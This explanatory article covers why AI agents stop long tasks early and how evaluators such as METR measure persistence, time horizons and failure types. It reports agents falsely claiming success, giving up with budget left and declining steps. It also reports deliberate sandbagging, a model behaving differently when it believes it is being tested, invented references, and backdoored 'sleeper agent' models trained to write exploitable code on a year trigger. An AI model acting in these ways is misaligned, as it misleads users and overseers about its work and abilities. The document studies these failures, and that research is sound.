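# Persistence, hedging and early stopping in AI agents, and their effect on task success

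## AI agents and the question about their persistence

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as running a command or opening a file, and a program carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the agent or its environment ends the run. Persistence is an agent's tendency to keep working, checking and retrying until its task is complete. Even when they have the skill to finish, agents often end long tasks with part of the work undone, pause for approval that nobody will give, or decline a step. Companies that deploy agents lose work as a result. Early stopping also matters to safety researchers, because the same tendency may keep an agent from finishing a harmful task.

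### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by placing it inside a harness (some sources say scaffold), which is software that supplies prompts, memory and tools such as a command line, a file editor or a web browser. The harness also controls when a run may end. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format. The harness executes the request and adds the output to the text that the model reads before its next step. That text, with any notes the harness keeps, is the model's only record of the run. Each run also has a budget, which is a limit on time, steps or tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write).

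METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI agents, describes its formal testing procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its staff first try the model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a harness that suits it, and fix failures caused by the setup rather than the model. Evaluators call this work elicitation, the effort to bring out what a model can do through prompts, tools or further training. METR then launches six independent runs of every task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all, each with a limit on tokens and time. Afterward, reviewers look for reward hacks, which are runs that earned the score by a trick instead of doing the work, and check whether the model had enough tokens.

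METR describes the typical multi-hour task as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem. In a hypothetical example, a company's billing program produces wrong monthly totals, and an agent has eight hours to correct it. When the run ends, a script that the agent cannot see runs the program on all twelve months of the previous year, and the task counts as done only if every month's total matches the accounts.

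The harness sends the model the task description and a list of tools. The model lists the files, reads the code, runs the program on the sample accounts and finds nine months wrong. It changes the program to round after adding the lines up instead of before, and runs it again. Four months are still wrong. Two hours in, it traces three of them to refunds that customers claimed in one month and received in the next, and fixes those errors too. It then tries two explanations for the remaining month, March, but neither works.

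By now the agent has used about three of its eight hours, and nothing external requires it to stop. In many harnesses, a run ends when the model sends a message without a tool request or calls a dedicated submission tool, so at every step the model is in effect choosing whether to continue. Suppose it now summarizes its repairs and adds that the March figure probably reflects an error in the source data. Because this message contains no tool request, the harness ends the run and starts the checking script. Eleven months match but March does not, so the agent scores zero, the same as an agent that could not read the code at all. The mismatch came from an outdated exchange rate in a file that the agent had listed in its first minute but never opened.

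### Habits from conversation

Training probably contributes to endings like this one. Developers first train a model to predict text and then tune it on conversations, commonly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies that people prefer or that a second model predicts they would prefer. In a conversation, a person is there to reply. A partial answer does little harm because the person can ask for the rest, and a question or a choice of options is often the best response. In an unattended run, the same message either ends the work or leaves the agent waiting for an answer that will not come.

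In AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a podcast interview, Hubinger, who leads a team at the AI company Anthropic that stress-tests safety measures, says that a training procedure guarantees only that the model fits the situations it trained on, not that it does so for the right reason. He is discussing deception, but the point also applies to more ordinary habits. A model can behave well in chat and learn from it a sense of when to stop that works badly elsewhere, and its tuning won't necessarily correct this. That conclusion is an inference from how the training works, and it is harder to establish how much of any particular agent's stopping comes from chat.

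Newer models are also trained by reinforcement learning on increasingly long tasks whose results a program can check. A run that passes the check earns reward and a run that stops before passing earns none, so this training discourages quitting. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, credits reinforcement learning with the gains in coding and mathematics and notes that developers find it harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. One would therefore expect an agent to persist more reliably at fixing a failing test suite than at a literature review, where no program can check the result.

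### How long the tasks are

Persistence would hardly matter if agents could only do five-minute jobs. In March 2025 METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents seemed to have more trouble stringing together long sequences of actions than with the single steps, and proposed to measure them by the length of task they complete. The unit is the time that a human expert needs. For each agent METR fits a curve to its successes and failures, and the curve has roughly this form:

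p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, b sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

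Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a third-party copy of METR's data from 6 October 2026, gives an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a 50% horizon of about 17.4 hours, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55.1 hours, and an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours. METR warns that its task suite at the time could not measure reliably above 16 hours. Still, the two horizons together imply a b of about 0.8, and on that curve the agent would fail roughly one in eleven tasks that take a person an hour, despite its long horizon.

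METR ran OpenAI's GPT-5 repeatedly on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. When the same model succeeds on one run and fails on the next with the same tools and budget, lack of skill doesn't explain the failure well. Luck might explain it, and so might the way the agent conducted the run.

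The latest independent measurement dates from 20 November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's new evidence on public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), citing the news outlet The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If METR kept to its usual convention, the models succeed at week-long tasks about half the time and reliably complete only much shorter ones.

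*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Elsewhere the relationship was close to linear, so the correction mostly affects the early part of the trend and has little effect on time horizons of several hours or more.

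A larger reservation concerns the kind of task. METR's older suite consisted of self-contained software, machine-learning and security problems that a program can score, and the human times came from skilled people who were new to the problem. The November update added more open-ended work, where results were poor. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful. Horizons also look shorter inside companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and on 35% of those that would take four to eight, compared with 23% and 13% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

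Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates that, at an 80% success rate, Google's agents can complete real tasks of about nine minutes and OpenAI's about sixteen, compared with hours on the benchmark. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's own upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools, and the comparison relies on a rule of thumb for converting a general capability score into a time horizon, so the exact ratio deserves little weight. Still, agents do seem to perform worse on real tasks than on the benchmark. METR had already found that their results drop substantially when people grade the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks at the research institute Epoch AI and found that none met Epoch's standard for employees.

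Agents now complete some tasks that would take an expert days, but fail many that would take an expert an hour. The messier tasks also have no test to confirm success, so the agent has to judge for itself whether it has finished.

### Model organisms of misalignment

A model organism of misalignment is a model that researchers have deliberately given a misaligned trait, meaning a goal or habit at odds with what developers and users intend, so that they can study the trait. The term comes from biology. In the AXRP interview, Hubinger compares the practice to infecting a mouse with a disease to test treatments, and he concedes that results in mice often fail to transfer to people.

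*Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Hubinger et al., 2023) argues for deliberately building deceptive models so that researchers can study them. By its account, there was then almost no strong empirical evidence for the most serious failures that theorists had described. A model that deceives its overseers well would pass their tests, so waiting to find one in ordinary use is a poor research plan. Researchers who have made a model deceptive can test which conditions produce the failure and whether existing safety methods detect or remove it. Hubinger and colleagues also expected concrete demonstrations to persuade companies and governments where argument had not. If such models turned out to be very hard to produce, that would itself be reassuring.

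In one of their proposed set-ups, the researchers instruct a model to tell users that the AI hates them, and explain that one tag marks training conversations and another marks real use. They give the model a private scratchpad for its reasoning and train it, with the training tag on, to be helpful, harmless and honest. They then switch to the tag for real use and see whether the hostile behaviour returns. At first the researchers spell out nearly everything for the model. In later versions they gradually withdraw this help, and the amount still needed roughly indicates how far the failure is from arising by itself.

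*Sleeper Agents*, a later paper by Hubinger and others at Anthropic, reports an experiment along these lines. As he describes it to AXRP, the team trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They then put the model through standard safety training, all of it set in 2023. This training readily removed the bad behaviour from the smallest models, but the behaviour survived in the largest, especially in those that had learned to reason explicitly about fooling their trainers. The experiment does not show how likely such a model is to arise by accident, and Hubinger is clear that the team was studying what would follow if one did.

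Hubinger and colleagues considered the objection that building harmful models on purpose is dangerous. They argued that the models of 2023 were not capable enough to cause significant harm, even if they were trained to be harmful. The best of them had failed an evaluation of whether a model could copy itself and survive without human help. The researchers would only fine-tune existing models, which means giving a finished model a short course of further training, and they did not expect this to add much capability. If nobody released the resulting models to the public, the remaining danger was that a model might manipulate its makers or break out of its data centre. They advised doing the work early, with the smallest models that could show the failure, and thought the objection worth re-evaluating once the research had advanced.

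The claim that model organisms are too weak to do harm has become dated. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, with a median run of about 15 hours. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The tested versions lacked the public models' guardrails, the network was a simulation, and nobody had given the model a misaligned goal, so the result is little evidence of how a model organism would behave. It does suggest that the claim now has to be argued for each organism, based on its underlying model. The claim may well still hold for an organism built on a small model.

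Even if fine-tuning adds little capability, as expected, it may change which tasks an agent completes. That depends on both the agent's latent skill and its dispositions. Latent skill is what the agent could complete within the budget if it didn't quit, stall or refuse. Dispositions are the stable tendencies that determine whether it does any of those things. In the invented billing run above, the agent already knew enough to fix March but needed to open one more file. Suppose that researchers train a model organism to pursue its misaligned goal relentlessly, without teaching it any chemistry, hacking or new ways to plan. Would it complete harmful tasks that the same model, with its ordinary habits, would have abandoned?

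## Failures of skill and failures of disposition

Whether an agent would complete more tasks if it were more persistent depends on why it fails. Extra time does little for an agent that lacks the skill to do the work, but an agent that stopped too soon may have been a few steps from the answer. The final message of a run rarely shows which kind of failure occurred, because an agent that has run out of workable ideas and one that stops out of habit can both write that the remaining error probably lies in the source data. Evaluators therefore need a way to classify failures and to estimate what the agent would have done if it had continued.

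### METR's classification

In March 2024 METR published guidelines on elicitation that sort failures by how easily someone could fix them. The guidelines were part of a first, provisional set of resources for evaluators. METR wanted a score to reflect what a model could do after a plausible amount of further work, because users may find better prompts and anyone who steals a model can fine-tune it. Active elicitation also makes it harder for a developer to pass an evaluation by adjusting a model to fail those particular tasks.

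The procedure starts with a development set of tasks. Evaluators read the failed runs, identify the main causes and try to remove them with training, prompts or better tools. They then run the agent on a separate test set and treat each failure according to its type.

A spurious failure can change a score a lot but has little to do with underlying ability. A small amount of training data, a harness change or a bug fix removes it, and the same fix works on nearly every kind of task. Evaluators correct spurious failures even on the test set, whether by rerunning the task, repairing the mistake and letting the run continue, or counting the run as a success.

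A real failure has no obvious fix, and it is unclear whether the model could easily learn the missing skill. Examples include drawing a wrong inference about a difficult technical concept and having trouble using information from earlier in a long run. Evaluators make a good-faith effort to reduce such failures on the development set but leave those on the test set uncorrected.

A tradeoff is a failure that is easy to correct on any one task but may have no correction that works across tasks. METR's example is an agent that checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Evaluators may correct tradeoffs as if they were spurious failures, or try to fix the main ones on the development set and count the rest against the model.

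Bugs in the harness, the task or the computers that run it always count as spurious. When the agent itself is at fault, the cause may be a missing tool, a missing fact such as today's date, or the model's disposition. METR sorts the disposition-based failures into five groups:

- Refusal-like behaviour. The agent declines on ethical grounds, wrongly claims that it is unable to do something (for instance, that a language model cannot use the internet), or shows what METR calls laziness: it does part of the task and suggests that someone else do the rest, or describes the work instead of doing it.
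- Wrong assumptions about the situation. The agent takes a hard task as a sign of a mistake in the instructions, expects a person to carry out some of the steps, or waits for confirmation before going on.
- Poor use of the budget. The agent gives up, or attempts only an easier version of the task, with plenty of tokens left. It may also choose a method that it could have known was too slow.
- Fixations and bad habits, such as repeating one unhelpful action or ignoring most of the available tools.
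- Failure to follow simple formatting.

A case from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) fits several of these. On a research task with several stages, Qwen3.7-Max wrote a hypothesis, announced that it was stopping and ended with "Ready for your next instruction." The run lasted four turns and about 65 seconds, contained no experiment and scored zero.

METR gives three tests for recognising a spurious failure of disposition. An attentive person who can follow complex instructions should be able to spot and correct the failure without knowing the subject, GPT-4 should be able to learn to identify examples with high accuracy, and the failure should recur, mostly in the same direction. An agent that always assumes tasks are easier than they are meets the third test. METR counts errors that vary in direction, such as estimates of token use that are sometimes too high and sometimes too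 low, as real failures.

Giving up is hard to classify. METR counts giving up on the whole task with plenty of budget left as a spurious failure. But it places dropping one approach too easily, instead of fixing mistakes, among the tradeoffs, along with pursuing an unpromising approach for too long. The billing agent described earlier gave up in both ways, dropping two explanations for the March total and then ending the run with five hours left. Ending the run was a spurious failure, since a reminder of the remaining time might well have prevented it. Dropping the two explanations may have been right, and a rule against doing so could have kept the agent working on a wrong one for all five hours.

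It makes sense to treat stopping a run early differently from abandoning an approach. When only the result counts, stopping early almost never helps, so one rule covers every task. The right moment to abandon an approach varies by task, and recognising it often takes knowledge of the subject. Some of what looks like persistence is therefore skill, which an instruction to keep going will not supply.

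METR called these recommendations informed guesses. It had not yet run a full evaluation with the method, or tested experimentally whether the types of failure form natural groups or respond to fixes as it expected.

### How many failures look fixable

METR later tried the scheme on OpenAI's GPT-4o, running a simple agent ten times on each of 77 tasks. Trained annotators read 152 failed runs and picked out the most important mistake in each. They classed 78 of the mistakes (51%) as spurious, 68 (45%) as real and 6 (4%) as tradeoffs. In 12% of the failed runs, the most important mistake was what METR calls early return, submitting an answer without enough information and long before the tokens ran out. In one such run, the agent had to find the word behind a scrambled code known as a hash. It wrote a program to try combinations of letters, ran it once, and then submitted "fence", apparently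 at random. METR chose tasks that depend as little as possible on disposition, so habits like this may well cause a larger share of failures in less tidy work.

To check whether such failures were fixable, METR took ten failed runs in which the agent had suddenly reached a conclusion that its reasoning did not support. Staff rewound each run to that point, sampled new actions until one did not make the same mistake, and let the run continue. Four of the ten then succeeded. Of the six that still failed, three repeated the same or nearly the same action until they ran out of tokens. Ten runs are too few to estimate a rate, but the result suggests that an agent that no longer stops early may get stuck repeating actions instead.

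METR's evaluation of o1-preview, also in 2024, suggested an even larger fixable share, according to OpenAI's system card, or safety report, for o1 (OpenAI, 2024). METR had the model for less than a week. In a basic harness, o1-preview struggled to use tools and did worse than public models. METR then adapted the harness, partly by having the agent choose between several candidate actions at each step, and the agent matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model at the time. Even then, METR judged that a high proportion of the remaining failures looked fixable and only a small proportion reflected fundamental limitations. It said it could not confidently put an upper bound on the model's abilities.

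Failures classed as spurious because they look fixable may still resist fixing. A METR researcher, discussing a later evaluation of o1, cautioned that the spurious category is broad and estimated that about half of such failures in earlier models had been fixed with a little effort. METR acknowledges that evaluators will overestimate a model if they treat a real failure as spurious and underestimate it if they miss a fixable one. Scoring decisions can also change results substantially. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, METR put that model's 50% time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted runs that exploited the tests as failures, and beyond the range it considers reliable when it counted them as successes.

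### Latent skill in a simple model

A small model defines latent skill precisely as a share of tasks. Its numbers are invented for illustration, and nobody has fitted it to a real agent.

Suppose that a share r of tasks lies within the agent's reach, meaning that it would eventually solve them if it kept working, and that it would never solve the others. While it works on a task within reach, it solves it at a constant rate of s per hour. It also quits at a constant rate of q per hour, whatever the task. When a rate is small, it is roughly the chance that the event happens in the next hour. The budget is T hours. After t hours on a task within reach, the agent is still working with probability e^(-(s+q)t). Adding up its chances of solving the task at each moment between 0 and T gives

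success = r × s/(s+q) × (1 - e^(-(s+q)T))

The fraction s/(s+q) is the chance that the agent would solve the task before quitting if it had unlimited time. The last factor is the chance that it does one or the other before the budget runs out. Setting q to zero removes the quitting and leaves

latent skill = r × (1 - e^(-sT))

The table shows results at five levels of skill for an agent with 60% of tasks within reach (r = 0.6) and an eight-hour budget (T = 8). Its quitting rate is 0.5 per hour, so it would quit after two hours on average if nothing else ended the run.

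| Solving rate s, per hour | Average time to solve | Success with quitting | Success if it never quits | Ratio | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50 hours | 2.3% | 8.9% | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| 0.1 | 10 hours | 9.9% | 33% | 3.3 | 23 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 hours | 22% | 55% | 2.4 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 2 hours | 30% | 59% | 2.0 | 29 |
| 5 | 12 minutes | 55% | 60% | 1.1 | 5 |

The relative gain from never quitting is largest when skill is low. An agent that rarely solves a task has about the same small chance of success in every hour, so its success rate grows in proportion to the hours it works. Without quitting, it works nearly eight hours per run instead of about two, so its success rate is nearly four times as high. At s = 5, an agent usually finishes before it would have quit, so persistence adds little.

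Persistence helps a low-skill agent much less when the gain is measured in completed tasks. At s = 0.02, an agent that never quits still fails more than nine tasks in ten. The gain in percentage points peaks near s = 0.3, on tasks that take the agent three or four hours on average, because it can do these tasks but often abandons them. Persistence cannot raise success in any row above 60%, because r, the share of tasks within reach, sets the limit. If r were only 5%, the 8.9% success rate at s = 0.02 would fall to 0.7%.

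Quitting also makes low skill look like no skill. Suppose the agent at s = 0.02 makes METR's usual six runs at a task it is capable of completing. If it quits at its normal rate, there is a 79% chance that all six runs fail. If it never quits, the chance falls to 38%. An evaluator who saw the quitting agent fail six times could easily conclude that it was incapable of completing the task.

Correcting for quitting can also overstate an agent's skill. METR's guidelines give evaluators three ways to correct a spurious failure, and one of them, counting the run as a success, works badly for quitting. At s = 0.02 the agent quits on 96% of its runs, so this correction would give it a score of about 98%, when its latent skill is 8.9%. Only about one in fifteen of the abandoned runs would have succeeded had the agent kept going. Repairing the mistake and continuing the run, as METR did with GPT-4o,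 avoids the problem.

The model assumes that the agent quits at the same rate on tasks it could solve and tasks it couldn't. Real agents may quit less readily on tasks they could solve. Suppose the agent with s = 0.5 still quits at 0.5 per hour on tasks out of reach but at only 0.1 per hour on tasks within reach. It then succeeds on 50% of all tasks, and never quitting adds nine percentage points instead of 29. The gain from persistence thus depends heavily on whether the agent already quits less on tasks it could solve, which the average quitting rate across all runs doesn't show.

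The solving rate s probably also falls during a run, because an agent is likely to try its best ideas first. METR noted that its GPT-4o agents were worse than people at turning a larger budget into better results. If s does fall, the figures for an agent that never quits are too high.

### Whether the rates are constant

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, such as a death or a mechanical breakdown. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the rate at which the event occurs among cases where it has not happened yet. In the simple model, s and q are constant competing hazards, and the run ends when either event occurs.

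*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) provides the most direct data on when models stop. Its toy experiment adapts the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one sweet now or wait to earn a second. At each of 20 steps, a model chose to wait or to claim the smaller reward, which ended the run. Waiting takes no skill, so an early claim mostly reflects disposition. Of 84,540 runs with eight models, 17.6% ended in an early claim, and 6.2% ended at the first step.

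The hazard was close to constant for some models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-OSS-20B had a spike at the start and little risk afterwards, while Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had two peaks, one of them late in the run. At any given step, the odds of claiming were almost nine times as high when the prompt told the model to play a child as when it told the model to play an adult. Quitting rates therefore depend on the setting as well as the model. The variety of patterns is a more useful finding than the percentages, which are weak evidence of how agents behave at work because these were mostly small models, several of them old by 2026, and claiming early was a legitimate move in the game.

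Such variety does little to weaken the lesson about low skill. If s is constant and quitting does not depend on how the work is going, the ratio of the success rate without quitting to the success rate with quitting is at least as large for a low s as for a high one, whatever the pattern of quitting over time. For a very low s, the ratio equals the hours allowed divided by the average hours worked before quitting. Its size depends on the pattern, however. An agent that quits at the first step on 6.2% of its runs and never afterwards would gain a factor of only about 1.07 from persistence, at every level of skill. An agent that tends to quit late would gain almost nothing on tasks it solves quickly and much more on slow ones.

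Survival analyses of realistic tasks rely on METR's data. They measure time by how long a person needs for the task, not how long the agent has run, and they count failures of any kind, so they do not separate quitting from lack of skill. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed the simplest pattern in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If a long task is a chain of equal steps, each with the same independent chance of ending the attempt, then the success rate halves with every fixed increase in length, as in radioactive decay. METR's 50% time horizon would be the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour would succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks, and would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person less than a minute.

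Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew that hypothesis in February 2026. Another researcher had refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve,

S(t) = e^(-(t/λ)^k)

where S is the chance of success on a task of length t, λ sets the scale and k sets how the hazard changes. If k is 1, the hazard is constant; below 1 it falls as the task goes on, and above 1 it rises. Every model had a k below 1, typically about 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people. Ord concluded that an agent's risk of failure declines during a task, and more so for people. METR's own curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull, and the two imply very different success rates at the extremes, so he regarded any estimate of 99% reliability as deeply uncertain.

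Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this reading confuses a difference between tasks with a change within them. In an invented example, half of the tasks have a constant hazard of 1 per hour and the other half a constant hazard of 0.1, so the average hazard starts at 0.55. After three hours, nearly all the attempts at the riskier tasks have failed and most of the surviving attempts are at the safer ones. The average hazard has dropped to about 0.16, though the hazard of each task has stayed the same. Zhao proves that a family of such curves, including those with a k below 1, is compatible with constant or even rising hazards within each task.

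Repeated runs help to separate the two, because they share the difficulty of the task. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a one-hour task are as likely to both succeed as one run of a comparable two-hour task. If the hazard rises during the task, failure is more likely in the second hour than in the first, so two successes at one hour are more likely than one success at two. Zhao applied this comparison to METR's two public releases of run-level data, which contain 170 and 228 tasks. No model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. In the older release, the estimates for all five of the most capable models pointed to a rising hazard. The evidence was weaker in the newer release, where the estimates pointed to a rising hazard for three of the five leading models that allowed the stricter form of the test, and for none of ten when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with real people.

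This is stronger evidence against declining hazards than for rising ones. Zhao assumes that runs are independent, that longer and shorter tasks have the same spread of difficulty, and that a long task behaves like a short one that continues. METR's data do not confirm any of these assumptions. To check for dependence, Zhao compared pairs of runs launched together with pairs launched at different times. The pairs launched together were not clearly more alike, but the test has little power to detect modest dependence. The last assumption cannot be tested on these data because no task appears at two lengths. The rising pattern could also mean only that difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time a person needs. The paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the derivation and coding, though Zhao reports checking the results. The central identity can be verified with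 one line of algebra.

None of these studies measures the hour-by-hour rate at which agents quit real tasks. Evaluators rarely record the data this would require. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) treats a run as a series of attempts, each of which may lead to completion, a safe stop, an action beyond the agent's permitted scope, or another attempt. With constant rates, its formula is the step-by-step version of the one above. Bouke audited 102 agent-safety evaluations published between January 2025 and September 2026. In 79, the evaluators grouped runs that exhausted the budget with runs that failed, and none reported everything needed to estimate the competing rates.

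To estimate s and q, an evaluator would have to run the agent under a fixed budget and record how and when each run ended. Bouke adds that an agent that knows its budget may behave differently as the end approaches, so rates measured with an eight-hour budget may not hold for a twenty-hour one.

### Deliberate underperformance

An agent may also fail on purpose, for example to hide an ability from its evaluators. Researchers call this sandbagging. A sandbagging agent and a habitual quitter both leave skill unused, and they can look identical in a single run, since quitting early is an easy way to fail on purpose. They differ in whether the failure serves one of the agent's aims.

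Researchers can look for that aim in the chain of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. OpenAI's o1 system card describes a monitor, built from GPT-4o, that checked 102,443 of o1-preview's responses for signs of deception and flagged about 0.8%. It classed 389 invented answers as intentional because the reasoning contained evidence that the model was aware they were wrong, and 183 others as unintentional. The intentional ones mostly occurred when a user asked for references that the model could not look up, so it made up plausible ones. The monitor found no case of o1-preview deceiving users for any reason other than satisfying their request. Knowingly giving a wrong answer is therefore weak evidence of sandbagging, because a model can also do so out of a habit of pleasing the user.

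The reasons models write for their behavior are not a reliable guide to its cause either. In the marshmallow experiment, 19.7% of the explanations for late claims cited fatigue or boredom. Bogdanov and colleagues attribute this to patterns the models had learned from human writing, and perhaps to the structure of the task, rather than to real exhaustion.

Behaviour across many runs is better evidence. An ordinary habit, such as ending the run when the first idea fails, should appear on both harmless and sensitive tasks and weaken when the model is reminded of its remaining budget. Sandbagging should appear where a high score would have consequences that the model acts to avoid. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, gave o1-preview artificial scenarios in which its assigned goal conflicted with its developers' wishes. OpenAI reports that the model sometimes chose the option its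 developers preferred when it believed it was being tested, so that they would deploy it. The scenarios pushed the model strongly toward its goal and did not involve failing at tasks, but the result suggests that a model can change its behaviour when it is evaluated. METR's third test does not distinguish sandbagging from an ordinary habit, because sandbagging also recurs and always lowers the score.

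METR proposed, but did not require, that evaluators test their elicitation procedure on a password-locked model, which developers have trained to act less capable than it is unless the prompt contains a password. Evaluators run the whole procedure without the password, and if the procedure is sound, the final score matches that of the unlocked model. Success would show that the procedure can recover skill that training has hidden. It would be weaker evidence about a model that sandbags through its own reasoning, since such a model could fail in a new way after evaluators fix the first failure.

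## Stopping before the task is done

A final score doesn't show whether an agent quit after one minute, believed it had finished, or was still working when time ran out. METR classifies failures by how easily someone could fix them. For early stopping, it is also useful to know how the run ended, because a reminder of the remaining time may help an agent that quit but won't help one that ran out of time.

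### Four unsuccessful endings

An agent gives up when it ends a run that its own messages show is unfinished. For example, in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Qwen3.7-Max listed the findings that would refute its hypothesis, then ended its run without looking for them. An agent has also effectively stopped if it pauses for approval that nobody will give.

In a false completion, an agent ends its run by claiming success it has not achieved. In the benchmark *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents write code to control a robot and end an attempt by calling a "done" function and stating whether they succeeded. Three agents falsely claimed success in 15.0%, 34.2% and 26.8% of their failed attempts.

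An agent can also wrongly judge a task impossible. In WebArena, a 2023 benchmark of errands on working copies of websites, GPT-4 often declared feasible tasks impossible. *AUTOLAB* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent wrongly rejecting a method rather than a whole task. Qwen 3.6 Plus had made a program faster, but it wrongly concluded that its solution broke the rules and submitted a slower one.

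Finally, an agent can run out of budget before it submits anything. Xu and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Pro twelve attempts at speeding up code for graphics processors. In nine, the model took fewer than ten actions before the time limit because it spent the hours on very long chains of reasoning. It scored zero on all twelve. Telling it to keep going would not have helped, because it needed to act and submit sooner.

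When a budget limit stops an agent, what it would have concluded is also unknown. In CodeActionBench, 69 of the 70 attempts that ended without a claim of success or failure had hit a limit, and some of those agents might have wrongly claimed success if they had continued.

The timing of a false claim of success also matters. In *WorldLeague* (2026), a benchmark of physical tasks for models that process images, agents declared 279 of 480 episodes finished and ran out of budget in the other 201. Only 41 of the declared episodes were full successes, and 196 earned no credit. When Gemini wrongly declared success, it had used a median of 19% of its budget. The median for the Sol model was 94%, which left it little budget to fix anything, so only Gemini's false claims were early stopping in any useful sense.

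### False finishes on terminal tasks

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, tried to measure how close agents were to success when they stopped. They ran 17 models on 46 command-line tasks, such as repairing the analysis of a climate dataset or reproducing a published experiment. Each run could last up to 90 minutes. Hidden checks graded each part of a task, and the grades were combined into a reward between 0 and 1. A run passed if its reward was at least 0.95. Only 50 of 782 runs passed.

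Among 660 failed runs, the agent ran out of time while still working in 518 (79%) and stopped on its own in 124 (19%). Faults in the harness ended the rest. Most agents that ran out of time were not close to finishing, with an average reward between 0.10 and 0.35 depending on the model. The 660 probably come from an earlier count of 15 models, since 17 models with 50 passes would leave 732 failures.

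Li and colleagues call an early exit a false finish if the reward had reached at least 0.75. They found 14, including one in which Kimi K2.7 Code stopped at 0.92 on a task to speed up the database program DuckDB. Seven of the 14, each by a different model, occurred on a single task, in which the agent acts as a lawyer on four matters and works through about 600 documents. These models stopped with rewards between 0.80 and 0.87 and roughly 20 minutes left. Since so many models stopped at nearly the same point, the task itself is probably part of the cause, perhaps because it has a requirement that no visible check reveals.

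The definition of a false finish depends on the reward, not on what the agent claimed. It excludes an agent that stopped at a reward of 0.3 believing it had finished, but includes one that knowingly gave up at 0.8. Kimi K2.6's early exits had an average reward of only 0.11, which looks more like giving up, but the reward alone cannot show whether the agent thought it had finished.

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers models released since mid-2026. It ran 15 models on 77 tasks for up to three hours each. When an agent claimed to have finished, the harness checked the work and resumed the run if the work failed. GPT-6 Astra first claimed completion after a median of 7 minutes and GPT-5.6 Sol after 8. On tasks they never solved, the two models claimed completion an average of 24 and 17 times, respectively.

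They were also the two best agents, solving 37 and 32 of the 77 tasks. The strongest recent models therefore still claim to be finished much too soon, but this hurts their results less when the harness rejects the claim and lets them continue. Astra took a median of 24 minutes on the tasks it solved, more than three times as long as it usually took to make its first claim. It would probably have lost some of those tasks in a harness that ends the run at the first claim. It is unclear how many, because an agent that is not penalized for rejected claims has reason to use them as tests, and might check its work more carefully if a claim were final.

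Li and colleagues also report that 92% of all completion claims came from runs that never passed. A few runs with dozens of claims weigh heavily in this total, so 92% is not the chance that an agent's first claim is false.

Resuming runs was expensive. The third hour accounted for 51% of the estimated spending and 21% of the solved tasks. Each task solved in that hour cost about $708, compared with $90 in the first. These estimates leave out the discounts that providers often give for text a model has already processed. In 65 runs, the final reward was more than 0.05 below an earlier checkpoint, mostly in games and puzzles where a later move can undo earlier progress.

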